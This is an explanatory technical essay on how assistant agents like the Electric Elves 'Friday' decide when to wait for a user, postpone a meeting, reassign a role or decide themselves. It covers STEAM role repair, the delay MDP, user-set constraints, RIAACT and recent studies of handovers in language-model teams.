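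The 2025 text defines a task's lifetime as how long the task should last, in milliseconds from its creation. This could easily be mistaken for a forecast of when the person will answer. The text gives an example with a lifetime of one minute and a check every five seconds. If a user takes ten minutes on average to answer and her answer times are memoryless, she will take longer than a minute in 90 percent of cases. An agent that needs a person's decision should ask for a much longer lifetime.

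None of these MCP fields gives the time an answer is expected, when the agent will decide for itself, or what would be lost by waiting or postponing. The A2A fields listed in *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary, also lack this information. They are a state, an optional message, a timestamp and space for custom data.

A designer can put the missing information in the message or the custom data. Today's language models can understand "she usually answers within ten minutes; I will decide at ten past two" without a special field. But other agents can rely on receiving this information only if their developers have agreed on it.

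The notice should give the times by which half and 90 percent of answers usually arrive, along with the takeover time. These help teammates plan better than an average answer time alone, because a few very long waits can pull the average far above the typical wait, as in the TraceLab data. Teammates also need a way to reply with how much the wait is harming their work, since the agent's choice between waiting, postponing and deciding depends on that harm.

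## Giving the role to someone else

When a user does not reply, her agent can ask another person to make the decision, or give her part in the activity to another person. Suppose she is due to open a meeting with a progress report. If her agent, Friday, asks her project partner whether she is coming, it transfers control of the decision, but she is still expected to give the report. If Friday asks the partner to give the report instead, it makes a coordination change, and the meeting can start without her.

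A stuck robot often needs only to hand over control. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) simulates a program that sends each robot failure to one of two people. A remote operator takes 40 to 90 seconds to resolve it, and an on-site operator takes 10 to 50. The time limit is 100 seconds divided by one plus the urgency of the failure, so it is 50 seconds at an urgency of 1. The on-site operator can always meet that 50-second limit, but the remote operator often cannot. The robot keeps its task whichever operator helps.

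A team can reassign a role only if the substitute can perform it, agrees to do so and has no other duty that matters more to the team.

### How roles combine

In STEAM, the teamwork model behind the Fridays, the designer states how the members' roles contribute to a team activity. Tambe provides three relationships:

- **All needed.** The activity succeeds only if every role is performed. When scouts check a battle position while the rest of the company waits, the team needs both groups.
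- **Any one enough.** The activity succeeds as long as one member performs. A company can keep attacking until its last helicopter runs out of ammunition.
- **Dependency.** One member can perform only if another does. Helicopters flying in formation all depend on the leader.

Designers can require some participants and let others substitute for each other. For example, a meeting may need the customer and either of two engineers, so it can go ahead without one engineer but not without the customer. But if the first engineer can explain the fault only with the second one's data, the second engineer is also indispensable, even though the rule still requires only one of them.

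How much a person's silence matters therefore depends on how many of the people the meeting needs. If three people each have an independent 40 percent chance of being absent, a meeting that needs all three fails 78 percent of the time, and a meeting that needs any one of them fails 6 percent of the time. When any one of them is enough, the agent should usually let the meeting go ahead without postponing it or looking for a substitute.

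### Detecting and repairing a failed role

A team can replace a member only after noticing that the member's role has failed. Tambe's pilots could see that a helicopter had been destroyed, but his soccer players had to infer from a teammate's movements whether it was, for example, running forward to receive a pass. They often missed their teammates' failures, which is one reason the soccer team used only 38 percent of STEAM's rules. STEAM agents also learn of failures from teammates' messages, and they infer a failure when nobody has been assigned to a role or when no member of a subteam can perform.

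A user who has not answered may still be on her way, so Friday cannot tell whether her role has failed. It has to choose a time after which it will treat her silence as a failure, much as it chooses a takeover time.

If the role relationships imply that the activity can no longer succeed, STEAM starts a repair. The repair is itself a joint activity, with the same duty to inform. When a single failed role is the cause, the team looks for a substitute in four steps:

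1. Each member compares its own capabilities, and those of other members, with what the role requires. It leaves out whoever caused the failure.
2. It rules out anyone the team cannot spare, such as a member of an activity that needs all its roles, or one on whom everybody else depends.
3. A remaining candidate announces to the team that it is taking the role. A subteam's leader can also volunteer the subteam.
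4. The substitute drops any old duties that conflict with the new one.

If the failure affects only one member who depended on another, that member looks for someone else to depend on. If no substitute exists, the team jointly declares a complete failure, and the helicopters fly home together.

Tambe traces three breakdowns to a missing part of the scouting mission, and substitution solved one of them. When the orders named no scouts, another subteam volunteered to scout. No repair was possible in the other two cases, one where the only scout crashed and one where only a scout survived to reach the holding area.

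### Role failures in teams of language models

Many current teams consist of language models whose roles are written into their instructions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, distinguishes teams whose roles are fixed before work starts from teams whose agents choose or change roles as they go. It notes that fixed roles can be too rigid when something unexpected happens, but changing roles is not easy for these agents either. According to *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), a role prompt states duties in prose "with nothing to make them bind". STEAM's rules, by contrast, trigger a repair whenever a necessary role fails.

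Failures are also harder to see. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that agents can stall or produce wrong output that spreads through the team, whereas traditional models of distributed computing often assume well-defined kinds of failure.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a STEAM repair. It put a model known in advance to crash into groups of language models and counted how often the others noted its absence, took over its work or shared the work out. In the baseline, the others reacted in only 6 of 21 runs. Of their 13 reactions, 8 merely noted the absence, 2 were takeovers and 3 redistributed the work. Groups that knew the models' real names reacted about four times as often, and agents whose instructions did not mention their peers never reacted. A designer who wants agents to cover for a failed teammate should therefore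 build that behaviour in.

Agent teams can notice a problem without fixing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using AI tools to help label the faults. An agent detected the fault in a third of the runs, but no detection led to a response that removed the fault's effects. The sample contained only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often teams recover.

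In *MA-Mesh* (2026), separate proxy programs handle repair by monitoring the agents, applying time limits and moving a role to another agent when necessary. This is closer to STEAM. But with a time limit alone, the proxies would treat a slow human like a crashed program, so a designer would need to base the limit on how long people take to answer.

### Auctioning a research talk

STEAM's four steps do not include a way to choose among several suitable substitutes. Electric Elves used an auction, in which each Friday could bid on its user's behalf with two values, indicating whether she was capable of performing the role and whether she was willing.

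In the auctions for research talks, the auctioneer agent could close the bidding, wait for more bids or leave the choice to the team leader, but it could not move the meeting. To see why Scerri and colleagues ruled that out, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that no suitable speaker comes forward and the meeting has to be cancelled. Even if a delay removed this risk entirely, its expected benefit would be only a tenth of the harm of a cancellation, plus any gain from a better speaker. That would not justify moving the meeting if doing so is nearly as disruptive as cancelling it.

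Waiting for every bid would also have taken too long. If nine users answer independently, with memoryless answer times that average two days, the seventh bid arrives after 2.7 days on average and the ninth after 5.7, so the last two add three days.

The group ran seven auctions, almost certainly in 2000, although the article also dates them to 2001. Each drew four to nine bids from the nine users, and only one drew a bid from everybody. The agent closed five, and a person decided the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor giving the talk. One winner had bid as willing but not capable, so the team could accept a less than ideal candidate.

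Scerri himself won the first two auctions, chosen once by a person and once by the agent. Repeated assignments to the same user were one reason for involving the team leader. The auctions found speakers without anyone having to recruit them by email, but Scerri and colleagues did not measure whether the choices were good.

The auctioneer first used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model from which a program computes the best action in every situation. Scerri and colleagues noticed that the auctions varied little from week to week, because the loss from waiting was the same each time and differences between bidders largely cancelled out. They replaced the general code with three lines of code that waited for input and then closed the auction at a time that depended on the number of bids. They used the logs of three auctions to compare how much of the available time was left when each version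 closed.

| Auction | Bids | Time left, MDP | Time left, three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August | 8 | 29% | 23% |

Both versions produced the same result. In a four-day auction, the largest gap in the table would be less than six hours. Three auctions is a small sample, but they suggest that a fixed rule is enough when the same role comes up repeatedly under similar conditions. Finding a last-minute substitute for a missing attendee is different, because the time available and the importance of the role vary.

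### Letting people choose while the team carries on

People may prefer a particular substitute for reasons that no agent knows. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes two Fridays that volunteer their users for two roles in a demonstration. Both users are junior, and the head of department wants someone more senior. The head overrides the team's assignment but not the Fridays' decisions to volunteer their users, because neither decision was wrong.

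The group extended a planning tool so that a person could reassign roles while the agents were running. The tool inferred the team's state from messages the agents already exchanged, and explained what a failure meant for the rest of the plan. Each warning came with a picture of an animal, which was larger for more severe problems.

A person who has to watch a tool can still hold up the team, so in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri and colleagues treated coordination tasks as separate roles. The auctions had already done something similar by making the auctioneer a role. If choosing a new scout is a role, a program can consider whether a human should perform it. Their mobile agent then gets a person's input or makes the choice itself, while the other team members continue with work that does not depend on the answer.

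The group described its results with unmanned aircraft as initial. They support the claim that people can take part in this way more strongly than the claim that people's choices improve the outcome. How much the team can do while a person decides depends on how its roles relate. If any one scout is enough, the search continues, but if the team needs every role filled, it will soon have to stop.

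### When a substitute is better than a delay

In the worked example, where the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2, suppose the agent can end the wait by giving the role to a substitute. The table shows the expected utility, using the best timings in each case, for different net values of the substitute. The net value is the value of the substitute's performance minus the utility lost in the handover.

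| Net value of the substitute | Ask, then reassign | Ask, postpone, then reassign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.62 | 7.66 |
| 4 | 7.10 | 7.76 |
| 6 | 7.67 | 7.89 |
| 8 | 8.41 | 8.06 |

A substitute worth 2 is no better than the agent's own decision. One worth 6 raises the expected utility to about 7.7, as does the option to postpone. Once the substitute is worth more than about 6.9, postponing first is no longer worthwhile. The agent should also hand over sooner to a better substitute, after 8 minutes if the substitute is worth 8 and after 13.5 minutes if it is worth 4.

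These figures assume that the substitute can start immediately. If a substitute worth 8 needs five minutes to get ready while the team waits, the plan without a delay is worth 7.76. If the substitute needs ten minutes, the agent would have to hand over the role within a minute of asking, and the plan is worth only 6.54, so postponing the activity is better.

A firm deadline favors finding a substitute because the activity can't be postponed. The agent has to ask early enough for the substitute to reply and prepare. An agent can move a meeting at the last minute, with some disruption, but a substitute lecturer needs time to prepare. Asking several candidates at once, as in the auctions, makes a quick reply more likely than asking them one by one.

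### What a handover loses

Recent experiments with language models suggest that a handover can lose more than designers expect. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared agents that kept their memory with chains of agents that passed on only a note. After eight generations, a chain had got about as far as an agent with a memory had after four. The notes lost between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from its history. Nothing was lost on tasks that the model learned quickly or could not learn at all, and the loss was greatest on tasks in between. A routine role may therefore be easy to hand over, while a half-understood problem may not be.

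In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over interrupted tasks with either the project files alone or the files and a record of the earlier work. In a repeat test, the record reduced the median number of steps by 43 to 59 percent. The share of tasks solved also rose, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

The best form of the record can depend on who takes over. *AgentBaton* (2026) interrupted tasks 30 and 75 percent of the way through. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, a log file generally worked at least as well as the full context and usually reduced the cost. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, the full context led to higher accuracy in most cases for two of the three stronger models. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) also found that the value of continuing another model's work depends on the direction of the handover.

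These were software agents, and people may hand over work differently. But a user who isn't responding can't write a handover note for her substitute, so the agent should keep a usable record of her part of the work before anyone has to replace her.

### When the user answers after all

Reassigning a role can settle the question the agent asked. If Friday asks its user whether she will give the progress report, then gives it to her partner before she replies, it has in effect answered no for her. A delay would have left the report with her. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes a similar fault in approval prompts, which may reach people after the meaningful decision has been made. The agent should reassign the role only if it would be willing to take it from her without her answer.

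It should also withdraw the question so that others do not wait for her answer, or replace it with one that still matters, such as whether she wants to attend as a listener.

A reassignment is also hard to reverse. By the time the user answers, the substitute may have prepared, dropped other work and told colleagues. In STEAM, the substitute deletes its conflicting commitments, so the team would have to assign those duties again if it returned the role. Taking a talk back from a person may also cause resentment, which the estimate of the handover's drawbacks left out.

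The agent can avoid some of this by asking the substitute to stand by while the user keeps the role. The team then needs only one of them to perform. In the example, suppose a substitute worth 8 needs ten minutes to prepare and starts when Friday asks the user. If the substitute takes over after ten minutes without an answer, the plan is worth 8.38, before subtracting any loss from the preparation. The best plan without a standby is worth 7.66, so the standby is worthwhile if the preparation reduces the plan's value to the team by less than about 0.7. The substitute should know from the start that the preparation may be unnecessary.

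## Computing a policy and letting people limit it

The plans compared so far fix their timings in advance and assume that the user stays in one place, but Electric Elves users moved around during the day. Suppose Friday's user takes ten minutes on average to answer at her desk, so Friday plans to postpone a meeting after 8 minutes of silence and take over after 30. If she leaves the building after 6 minutes, her answers may take an hour, and the rest of the plan is no longer suitable. In the Electric Elves figures for a small meeting, adding a delay slightly raised the plan's value while the user was in her office but lowered it when she was away from the department. Scerri and colleagues therefore concluded that Friday had to change strategy when its user changed location.

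Friday's best next action depends on where the user is now and hardly at all on how she got there. A Markov decision process (MDP) uses this to avoid planning for every path she might take. The designer lists the possible situations, or *states*, and a program finds the best action for each. The complete list of states and actions is a *policy*. With three possible locations and a check every five minutes, a policy for one hour has 36 actions, while a plan with a branch for every path would have to cover 531,441 paths.

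### What the delay MDP contains

Scerri and colleagues built an MDP that a Friday could use for any meeting. Each state combines several features:

- who currently has the decision
- the time until the meeting, as currently scheduled
- the original time, and how often the meeting has already moved
- the status of the meeting
- the user's location
- the user's answer, if there is one

These combine into about 2,800 states per meeting, mostly because the model divides time very finely. Friday cannot observe when its user will arrive, so the model uses her location as a proxy. A user who is still away from the department just before the meeting starts is unlikely to be on time.

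In each state, Friday can ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by one of several lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user will or will not attend. Waiting can be the best action even before Friday has asked, because the user can predict her arrival better closer to the meeting.

The designer also supplies *transition probabilities*, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action. If Friday asks or waits, one time step passes, during which the user may answer and may also move, for example from her office to the meeting room. The delay action takes no time, and its effect on the schedule is certain.

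### How a delay moves the clock

Like the formula for HDHA, the MDP represents a 15-minute delay by setting its clock back 15 minutes. In the worked example, suppose Friday asks at minute 0 and postpones at minute 10. The clock goes back to −5 and runs forward again. Half an hour after Friday asks, the losses from all the steps plus the penalty of 2 for the delay add up to 7.4, the same as in the earlier formula for the wait cost after a delay. In the abstract version of the model, time starts at 0, so a designer has to add earlier steps for the clock to go back to.

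A single clock is safe only if answer times are memoryless, because a delay that sets the clock back also makes Friday's question look more recent than it is. With the heavy-tailed curve used earlier, a user who has been silent for 30 minutes has a 27 percent chance of answering in the next 15. If a delay has set the clock back to 15 minutes, the model's estimate is 38 percent, and Friday will postpone too readily. A designer who expects heavy tails should therefore give the state a second clock that counts the time since the question and ignores delays.

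The transition table in the 2002 article also needs a correction. It gives the chance of an answer in a time step as the integral of p(t) over that step, which is right only for the first step after the question. For later steps, the designer has to divide the integral by S(t), the chance that the user is still silent when the step begins. In the worked example, ten minutes after the question, the printed entry gives a 14 percent chance of an answer in the next five minutes, but the correct figure is 39 percent. With no delay available, an agent that used the printed entry would take over after 10 minutes instead of 15, which lowers the value of asking from 6.62 to 6.17.

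### Working out the best action

The usual method for finding the policy is *value iteration*. The program gives every state a provisional value, then updates all the values repeatedly until they settle. Each update sets a state's value to that of the best available action, counting the immediate reward and the average value of the states that may follow.

With five-minute steps, the worked example can be solved by hand. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 2. Friday has already asked the user and has no delays left. At minute 15, waiting another step would lose the team 6.9, more than it could expect to gain, so Friday should take over, and the state is worth 2. At minute 10, waiting would lose 2.5, with a 39 percent chance of a user decision worth 10 and a 61 percent chance of reaching the minute 15 state, worth 2. Waiting is therefore worth 2.6 on average, which is more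 than the 2 from taking over, so Friday should wait. The calculation for minute 5 then uses the 2.6, and so on back to the start.

If one 15-minute delay is available with a penalty of 2, Friday can also move from minute 5 to minute −10, where the state with no delay left is worth 8.5. Postponing is then worth 6.5, and waiting is worth 6.4.

The table repeats the calculation for different locations. The user takes ten minutes on average to answer at her desk and an hour when she is out. In the last column, she has a 30 percent chance of returning to her desk every five minutes, and Friday can see when she does. Each entry is the value of the best action from that moment on.

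| Minutes on the clock | At her desk | Out for good | Out, but may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait (7.56) | wait (2.30) | postpone (4.80) |
| 5 | postpone (6.54) | take over (2.00) | postpone (3.68) |
| 10 | postpone (5.67) | take over (2.00) | postpone (2.37) |
| 15 | postpone (4.37) | take over (2.00) | take over (2.00) |

After five minutes without a reply from the user, Friday should postpone the meeting if she is at her desk but decide for itself if she has gone for the day, so no fixed list of times can handle both cases.

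The last column also helps explain why the real policy often began with one or two delays. A delay is valuable even when the user is unlikely to answer from where she is, if she may soon be back at her desk and able to answer.

### The reward function

The policy depends on the *reward*, a number that the designer attaches to each combination of state and action. Scerri and colleagues wrote a general reward function for teams and then filled it in for meetings. Without the details, it is

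R = value of the user's answer − λ1 × f1 − λ2 × f2 + λ3 × f3 + λ4 × f4

The λs are weights that set how much each term matters.

| Term | What it measures for a meeting | Matching input |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer | The value of her decision, counted when she answers | Quality of the human's decision |
| f1 | Disruption from rescheduling | Price of a change |
| f2 | Attendees' time lost if she arrives after the scheduled start | Wait cost, and the harm from a wrong announcement |
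| f3 | The value of holding the meeting, plus her own contribution if she attends | Quality of the agent's decision |
| f4 | The burden of contacting her, which is higher for a phone message than for a dialog box | None in the earlier formulas |

The general versions of f1 and f2 compare three expectations. Suppose a 3:00 meeting has been moved to 3:15, and Friday expects its user to arrive at 3:30. Then f1 depends on the 15 minutes between the original and current meeting times, and f2 depends on the 15 minutes between the current meeting time and her expected arrival. Moving the meeting to 3:30 would remove the f2 loss but increase f1.

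In auctions of research talks, Friday cannot move the meeting, so the original and current expectations are always the same and f1 has no effect. The most important term in these auctions is f2, which rewards the agent for finding a willing speaker early enough for them to prepare a good talk.

Designers should check the signs in these reward formulas before using them. In an earlier table of rewards for the abstract MDP, Scerri and colleagues print the wait cost and the delay penalty without minus signs. A program that maximized that reward would postpone as often as it could. The full function correctly subtracts both but adds f4, which they describe as a cost, so designers have to enter f4 as a negative number, or Friday will be rewarded for every interruption.

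As written, f1 depends on the state and not on the action, so a program that adds up rewards at every time step would repeatedly subtract the penalty for the same delay until the meeting started. To match the earlier formulas, the program should subtract the penalty once, when Friday makes the delay.

The quality of Friday's own decision follows from f2, f3 and the chance that the user will arrive on time, so it is not a separate input to this function. Suppose eight colleagues would lose 80 person-minutes by waiting ten minutes for a user who does not come, and her presence is worth 20. If Friday announces that she is coming, the team gains 20 if she arrives on time and loses 80 if she doesn't, so announcing this is better than starting without her only if she is more than 80 percent likely to do so. If her presence is worth 320, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Friday's decision is poorest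 near these thresholds, where asking the user helps most.

### One policy, step by step

Scerri and colleagues describe part of a policy for one class of meetings. Friday first asks its user for a decision, using a dialog box if she is at her workstation. If she chooses an action there, the decision is made. If she does not respond, Friday waits, and she may answer or move in the meantime. In one of the states that can follow, Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without asking her about the delay.

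In the letter notation this is HD, which covers only the actions taken in this case. The policy also has an action for the state after the delay, and for every state Friday would have reached if she had answered or walked to the meeting room. The earlier time-out, H(5)A, could respond only to five minutes of silence, wherever she was.

### Constraints from users

An optimal policy is only as good as its probabilities and rewards, and users often know things about themselves that the designer does not. Few of them could express this as a transition probability, and Friday might need many decisions, some of them bad, to learn it. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users set limits directly, through a form in which they picked values for the state's features. There were four kinds:

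- A *forbidden state* is one that Friday must have no chance of reaching.
- A *forbidden action* is one that Friday must never take in a given state.
- A *required state* is one that Friday must be certain to reach.
- A *required action* is one that Friday must be certain to take in a given state.

For example, some users forbade any state in which the meeting time was noon, which stopped Friday from delaying an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes. That rule covers only noon, so a 30-minute delay to 12:15 would still be allowed. A user who wants to protect her whole lunch hour needs a range, and the form accepted "greater than" and "not equal" as well as exact values.

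Users could also forbid every action except asking, for instance when they were in their offices at meeting time and were sure they would always respond. Such a rule removes the agent's planned takeover in those states. If a user is wrong and doesn't respond, her colleagues will wait in the meeting room, as they did with the first Fridays.

If a user's rules forbid every action in a state, they also forbid the state itself and any earlier action that might lead to it, however small the chance. For example, suppose the only action a user allows Friday in the last five minutes before a meeting is to ask her, and she also forbids it to ask while she is in another meeting. If she is in another meeting during those five minutes, Friday has no permitted action. Since she might walk into another meeting at any time, Friday may have to stop waiting long before then to avoid that situation. It could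 end up announcing her attendance early, without asking, although she meant both rules to protect her.

### Finding a policy that respects the limits

To compute a policy with constraints, Scerri and colleagues changed value iteration to give each state a three-part value, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F records whether Friday might break a forbidding rule from that state onwards. N is the set of requirements that Friday is certain to satisfy. U is the usual expected reward. At each update, F becomes true if the state or action breaks a rule, or if F is true for any state that might follow. A requirement enters N if Friday satisfies it immediately or if it is in N for every state that might follow.

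The program then prefers an action that cannot break a forbidding rule to one that might, whatever the reward. If actions tie on that, it prefers the one that satisfies more requirements, and if they still tie, the one with the higher expected reward. If a forbidding rule and a requirement conflict, Friday obeys the forbidding rule, although a designer can reverse this. Friday can also use the three parts to find conflicts and tell the user about them.

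The article proves that Friday has no chance of breaking a forbidding rule exactly when F is false at the start. It sketches a similar proof for requirements, with one exception. If Friday keeps asking a user until she answers, she will eventually answer in a memoryless model, but there is no fixed time by which she must. The algorithm treats such a requirement as unsatisfied.

The guarantees hold for the model, so a faulty GPS reading can still lead Friday to break a rule. There are also two gaps in the order of preference:

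- F does not distinguish a remote risk from a certainty. If every action has at least some chance of breaking a rule, the program goes on to compare requirements and rewards, and it may choose an action that breaks the rule for sure.
- An action satisfies "more" requirements only if it satisfies all those of the other action and at least one besides. If one action would satisfy only the first of two requirements and another only the second, the order does not rank them, so the designer needs a further rule.

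Scerri and colleagues measured the effect of constraints by pooling those of all Electric Elves users, ten distinct constraints in total, and adding them one at a time in five different orders. In a version of the delay MDP with 2,760 states, all ten together removed 1,180 states (43 percent) and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. They also halved the logarithm of the number of possible policies, so 10^1,400 policies, for example, would have been reduced to about 10^700. The users' constraints alone were therefore far from enough to determine what Friday should do, and no single user was able or willing to provide all ten.

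With the ten rules, computing the policy took 28 percent less time, and 53 percent less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states. Processing the rules took little time compared with the time saved. The main reason to allow constraints, though, is that they improve real decisions when the user knows something that is missing from the model. They can never raise the expected reward calculated from the model, since they only remove options.

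### Planning to the second

The meeting model divides time into steps, so Friday can act only at certain moments. In the worked example, which uses five-minute steps, the agent postpones at minute 5 instead of the best moment, minute 8.3, and this lowers the plan's value by only about 0.1. This timing error matters more when a fire leaves only seconds to decide, but very short steps would create too many states to compute a policy quickly.

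Schurr and colleagues avoided this choice in RIAACT, their system for fire engines, by using a *time-dependent* MDP. It has only a few discrete states, and in each state every action has a curve that gives its value for any amount of time left. The best action at any moment is the one whose curve is highest. Each action's duration is drawn from a probability distribution that the designer chooses.

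The seven states cover who has the decision, whether a decision exists, whether the other side agrees with it, and whether the task is finished. The four actions are to transfer the decision, decide, resolve a disagreement, and carry out the decision. The delay MDP treats a user's answer as correct, but in this model an agent that thinks the human has made a serious mistake can try to resolve the disagreement before carrying out the decision.

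None of the four actions is a delay, because the fire cannot be paused. The agents also have no action for interrupting a human who is already deciding. The threshold of 3.6 seconds before the deadline is therefore the point when it becomes too late for the human to start deciding.

Resolving a disagreement takes time, and the team gets nothing if the deadline passes. In one test, an agent decision was worth 5 if the human disagreed with it and 6 if both sides accepted it, so resolving a disagreement was worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time was more than five in six. Resolution took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best policy was to attempt it only with at least 14.8 seconds left. The published rewards for human decisions, 6 with agreement and 7.5 without, are probably swapped, since under them resolving a disagreement would lower the reward.

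Schurr and colleagues also ran their disaster simulation 50 times for each of five distributions of the time taken to resolve a disagreement, with 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control. The advantage of RIAACT's policy shrank as resolving took longer. When resolving took 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2, only about one attempt in twenty would finish in time, and the advantage was small but still statistically significant.

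A meeting's delay may therefore have to cover the time to settle a disagreement as well as the user's reply. In the worked example, the user has a 78 percent chance of answering within a 15-minute delay. If half of her answers lead to a disagreement that takes five minutes to settle, the team has only a 70 percent chance of reaching a final decision within the 15 minutes.

### Asking a question instead of handing over the decision

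When Friday asks its user to decide, it hands her the whole decision. Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about interaction for hospital decision making*, builds on a hybrid model by Cheng that also allows a partial transfer of control, in which the agent asks the user a question but still makes the decision itself. Both kinds of request carry a penalty for bothering the user, which serves the same purpose as f4 in the delay MDP.

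A partial transfer can gain as much as a delay. Suppose that in the worked example Friday asks only "Have you left yet?", the user answers in two minutes on average, and the answer raises the value of Friday's own decision from 2 to 8. Asking is then worth 7.67, almost exactly the same as handing over the decision and postponing by 15 minutes, and it changes no one's schedule. This depends on finding a question that is quick to answer and nearly as useful as the user's own decision. If she had left her phone behind, the question would be no better than a full handover.

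Jung also turns a full transfer into a question, "Can you take over the decision making?" The user gets the decision if she agrees, but she can also refuse, which the original Fridays' model did not provide for. A quick refusal helps an agent that is considering a delay, because the agent can then tell a user who is about to answer from one who never will. In the table of small policies, if the user will never answer, having the agent take over after five minutes is worth 2 and postponing is worth at most 1.3. But if she doesn't respond to the question at all, Friday is no better off and has used up one of the interruptions she will tolerate.

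In the hospital work, an emergency-room agent periodically updates its estimates of the available people and the task, including their expertise and how critical the case is, and then computes a new strategy. This handles events that nobody modeled, such as several ambulances arriving at once, better than a fixed policy does. But an agent that replans only from its latest estimates may overlook the benefit of postponing now when the right person could be free in ten minutes. The delay MDP takes that possibility into account.

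Cohen, Jung and colleagues, in *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, have each agent consider at the same time whether to ask others in the team to make the decision and whether to ask them questions. Friday could then leave the decision with its user and ask a colleague in the next office whether the user has left. If the colleague saw her leave for the airport, Friday has no reason to move the meeting by 15 minutes.

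## Checking whether buying time worked

Scerri and colleagues checked their computed policies by using the MDP version of Friday for months and by comparing its policies with the values their formulas give to HA, HDA and the other strategies.

### Seven months in one office

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Several people began using it daily only after the MDP version replaced the decision trees, so the figures from this period mostly describe the MDP version. Five to ten Friday agents usually ran at once, and some visitors had a temporary one. The number of users later fell sharply because people moved away and students graduated.

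The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250, so a few people account for much of the total. For most users, about half of the meetings moved, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these changes without the user, and people made the rest by hand. A meeting that moved several times counts once.

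Chalupsky and colleagues give different figures for the same deployment. They count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which 285 were rescheduled, 230 by agents and 55 by people. That means only a quarter of the meetings moved, and agents made 81 percent of the changes. Part of the gap may come from the cancelled meetings, or from comparing typical users with the whole group. Neither would explain why the totals differ by 400 meetings, and neither article explains the difference. A designer looking for a benchmark can conclude only that the Fridays routinely postponed meetings, about once a day across the group by Chalupsky and colleagues' count.

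Both articles report that group members sent each other few emails about being late and spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. Users would probably have noticed if this were wrong, but neither article gives the minutes spent waiting before or after the system was introduced. There may also have been few emails only because the agents were sending the notices. The system's popularity is not good evidence about delays either, because users relied heavily on Friday to order lunch, which used a simpler method than the delay MDP.

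The count of postponements also leaves out how many of them were followed by an answer, and even that number would overstate the benefit of postponing. In the worked example, the agent postpones after 8.3 minutes of silence and takes over at 30 minutes. Of the users who are still silent at 8.3 minutes, 89 percent answer in time. Without the postponement, the agent would have taken over at 15 minutes, and 49 percent of these users would have answered by then. More than half of the answers that follow a postponement would therefore have come without it.

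### No repeat of the serious errors

Scerri and colleagues consider the strongest evidence to be that the MDP version never repeated the first version's serious errors, such as cancelling the director's meeting. Its remaining mistakes were typically asking the user a few minutes too early. The researchers attribute the improvement to how the MDP weighs actions. A wrong cancellation now carries a large penalty, so Friday asks its user before cancelling. When its own decision would be poor, Friday can postpone the meeting instead of guessing at the end of a fixed time limit.

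The cap of three delays prevented any Friday from repeating the old error of moving a meeting fifty times, however badly it judged the situation.

It is unknown how often the first version made the other errors, so it is unclear how much their absence proves. If it made a serious error in one meeting out of 200, it would have only a 3 percent chance of getting through 700 meetings without one, and the clean record would be good evidence of improvement. If it made one in 1,000 meetings, the chance would be 50 percent, and luck could explain the record. The group also had no second office or set of users running the old version over the same months to compare against.

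The people who judged the errors had built the system and used it themselves. They acknowledge that user feedback is too subjective to show whether Friday's decisions were optimal, and claim only that the decisions were reasonable.

### Effects that the reward function left out

The users who came early so that their agent would not postpone the meeting may have saved their colleagues some waiting, but they did so by being punctual, not by having more time to decide. Their habit also makes the model out of date, because a user in her office becomes more likely to reach the meeting room on time once she is trying to prevent a postponement.

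Users also felt they had less privacy because their agents tracked them all day and posted their locations on a web page. Others worried about the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch.

The builders returned to such problems in a retrospective, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008). They still describe the deployment as successful, with almost a dozen assistants continually active for seven months. They single out lessons about privacy, adjustable autonomy and social norms in offices, and outline further research to address some of these concerns. An earlier version of the paper appeared in AAAI's *What Went Wrong and Why*, a collection of lessons from AI research and applications. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, bases its entry *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms* on the retrospective.

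Friday's reward function doesn't include privacy or social norms, so a Friday could follow its policy perfectly and still embarrass its user, for example by moving a meeting in a way that let everyone invited know she was late. A designer has to ask people about such effects because the agent's expected reward doesn't measure them.

### Where the formulas and the policy disagree

For the six situations described earlier, the table lists the value of adding a delay to HA, calculated from the formulas, alongside the strategy the MDP chose.

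| Situation | Value of adding a delay | Best strategy in the formulas | Strategy in the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in her office | +0.15 | HDA | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | −3.4 | HA | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting location | −0.1 | HA | HA |
| Large, in her office | −0.09 | HA | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | −6.9 | A or HA | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting location | −1.6 | HA | HA |

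The formulas favour a delay only in the first situation, yet the MDP opens with two delays in four of the six.

Scerri and colleagues report that the two match exactly, apart from a slight discrepancy in the first situation, if the delays at the start of the MDP's strategies are ignored. Without those delays, the printed strategies agree in all six situations, including the first, if a tie counts as agreement.

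They set the opening delays aside because Friday used them to find out whether its user was on her way, a benefit that the formulas leave out.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation. The MDP skips the opening delays only when the user is already at the meeting location, where Friday has least to find out. But the pattern also fits another explanation, that a delay gives a user who is elsewhere time to get to the meeting, even if she never looks at Friday's question. Users could request a delay for this purpose. The MDP's reward includes both benefits, and the table does not separate them.

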